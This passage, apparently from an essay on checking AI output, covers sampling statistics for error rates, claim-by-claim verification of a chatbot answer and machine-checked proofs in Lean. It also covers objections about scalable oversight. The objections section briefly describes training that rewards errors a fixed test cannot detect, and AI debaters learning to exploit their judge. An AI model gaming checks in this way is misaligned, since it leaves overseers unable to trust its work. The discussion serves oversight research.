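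Suppose an AI tool produces 100,000 claims a month, and staff check a random sample of 300 and find no errors. They can then be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, which could still mean up to 1,000 false claims a month. A single error in the sample would raise that limit to about 1.6%. To lower it to 0.1%, staff would have to check 3,000 claims and find no errors.

This calculation assumes that staff recognise every error they check. They can test this by planting errors, as *Known Good, Known Bad* recommends. If they find only 40 of 50 planted errors, they are missing a fifth, and the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%. Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones, in which case the limit should be higher still.

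Staff may also save time by checking several claims from the same article, but this makes the sample less informative if errors cluster. Suppose the 300 claims come from 30 articles, ten from each. If every article were either entirely right or entirely wrong, staff would learn no more from checking ten claims in an article than from checking one. They would in effect have checked 30 items, and the limit would be 10%. When errors cluster only partly, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of claims checked per article and *ρ* runs from 0 (errors in the same article are unrelated) to 1 (all its claims are right or wrong together). With ten claims per article and a *ρ* of 0.2, the 300 claims are equivalent to about 107 independent claims, and the limit is 2.8%.

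Choosing each claim separately from the whole month's output avoids this problem, but the average error rate can be low even when some articles are full of errors. A rate of 0.9% could mean one false claim in each of 900 articles, or 45 articles of 20 claims in which every claim is false. In İlter's corrected audit, two of the 50 papers contained 11 of the 13 fabrications. Someone who checked every reference in ten randomly chosen papers would have had a 64% chance of missing both of those papers. Staff should therefore choose claims one at a time to estimate the error rate, and check the rest of the article whenever they find an error.

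Bodkin and colleagues use similar reasoning to plan their audits. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in 20 would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. They also assume that failures are independent, so a company whose failures were all in one team would need to audit every team.

### Checking the answer about the levee

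A chatbot's answer about a flooded town might contain a quotation from the mayor, a citation and a photograph. How much checking it needs depends on who will use it. A curious reader might stop after a quick search, but a reporter should not, because publishing a false quotation could ruin the mayor's reputation. The reporter would split the answer into claims and look for an outside source for each.

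| Claim | Outside source | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The mayor said those words to the council | The clerk's recording of the meeting | Settled if the chatbot named the meeting, otherwise perhaps "could not be checked" |
| The 2016 article exists | The contents list of the journal issue | Almost always settled |
| The article warned that the levee might fail | The article itself | Settled if the article exists |
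| The levee broke that morning | The river gauge and other people's pictures | Probably settled |
| The photograph is a true record of the breach | The original file and the photographer | Often "could not be checked" |
| The authorities had a warning | The council's letters and reports | Open, even if everything above is true |

The last row is the user's actual question. Even if the article is real, the mayor could have been right that nobody showed it to the council. A system that scored the answer as five correct claims out of five would miss this.

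Software can look up the journal issue in seconds, while a person may have to telephone the clerk. An AI critic might help by pointing out that the answer doesn't establish whether anyone at the council received the article. A debate about whether the mayor said those words would help much less, because neither debater was at the meeting.

The reporter would save the exact question, the answer, the date and the model's name. If the newspaper learned after publication that the article was invented, it would correct its story and check its other stories that relied on the same chatbot.

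### Machine-checked mathematics

In mathematics, software can check an entire argument. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, so a reader doesn't have to trust the author or follow the steps. Eigner and colleagues report that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release have Lean versions. OpenAI warns in its notes that some of the others could have problems.

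Lean checks the proof of a formal statement, which someone has to translate from ordinary mathematical language. The proof can be correct even if the statement differs slightly from the one the mathematician meant. Eigner and colleagues describe work by Bastounis and colleagues, who found such mismatches in a published Lean version of a proof about the equations of fluid flow. One estimate used *m* + 5 derivatives where the original had *m* + 4. In another example, a translation changed "odd" to "prime", and the formal statement still passed Lean's checks. Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no program can always detect an unfaithful translation.

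A person still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, but this is far less work than checking a long proof. Eigner and colleagues recommend translating the formal statement back into plain words, much as a librarian rephrases a request and asks whether the rephrasing is right. They also list every reading of an ambiguous claim. In their trial, one claim had two readings, and the software proved one and refuted the other.

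### Objections and replies

Most AI output can't be checked with a tool like Lean, and much of it can't be checked against an outside record either. No archive can show whether a research plan is wise or a forecast for 2035 is sound. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human judgement is too limited for research tasks of this kind, and that it is unclear whether debate and similar methods work on them. Plans and forecasts contain some checkable facts, and AI agents can leave much fuller records than human authors usually do. A reviewer can also mark the main conclusion "could not be checked" and avoid relying on it alone. But the objection is largely right on this point, because a bad plan can rest entirely on correct facts and none of the six practices would reveal that.

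Another objection is that the checker may know less than the model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a study of four games in which oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. The best reply is that checking an answer can take less knowledge than producing it. A librarian who knows nothing about levees can establish that a cited article about them doesn't exist. Specialists can also rule out wrong answers without knowing the right one, an idea that *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) develops. A cardiologist who can't explain a patient's symptoms may still be able to rule out a heart problem.

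People also make mistakes in simple checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. If those rates were 10% and 5%, at most about 15% of false claims would survive one check, and about 0.3% would survive three independent checks. But if three people consult the same mistaken web page, their checks are not independent, and the true figure could be much closer to 15%.

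A more capable model may also make errors that pass every check people know, even without any intent to deceive. If a developer rewards a model whenever its work passes a fixed test, training favours whatever passes, including errors that the test can't detect. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI debaters learned to exploit the weaknesses of the AI judge that trained them. Asking the model to check itself won't solve this. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) points out that self-checks can't find errors that a model makes consistently.

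Developers can use several independent kinds of evidence and keep some checks out of training. When someone finds a new kind of error, developers can recheck old samples for it, and published corrections let other organisations do the same. These measures reduce the risk but can't show how many unrecognised errors remain. The rule of dividing by the sample size covers only errors the checkers would recognise, and planted errors test checkers only on the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

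Finally, some agent actions can't be corrected afterward the way an article can, such as sending a payment abroad or deleting a file that has no backup. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that agents also act faster than people can review their work. Magazine fact-checkers are a better model for overseeing agents than fact-checkers who publish verdicts on public claims, because magazine checkers finish before anyone reads the article. An agent could likewise prepare a payment and wait for a person to compare the account number with the original invoice. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a complementary method, with formal guarantees, for restraining agents while they are in use. Checking everything beforehand is slow, so a company that wants this protection must limit how many irreversible actions its agents can take and give up some of the speed that made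 them attractive.
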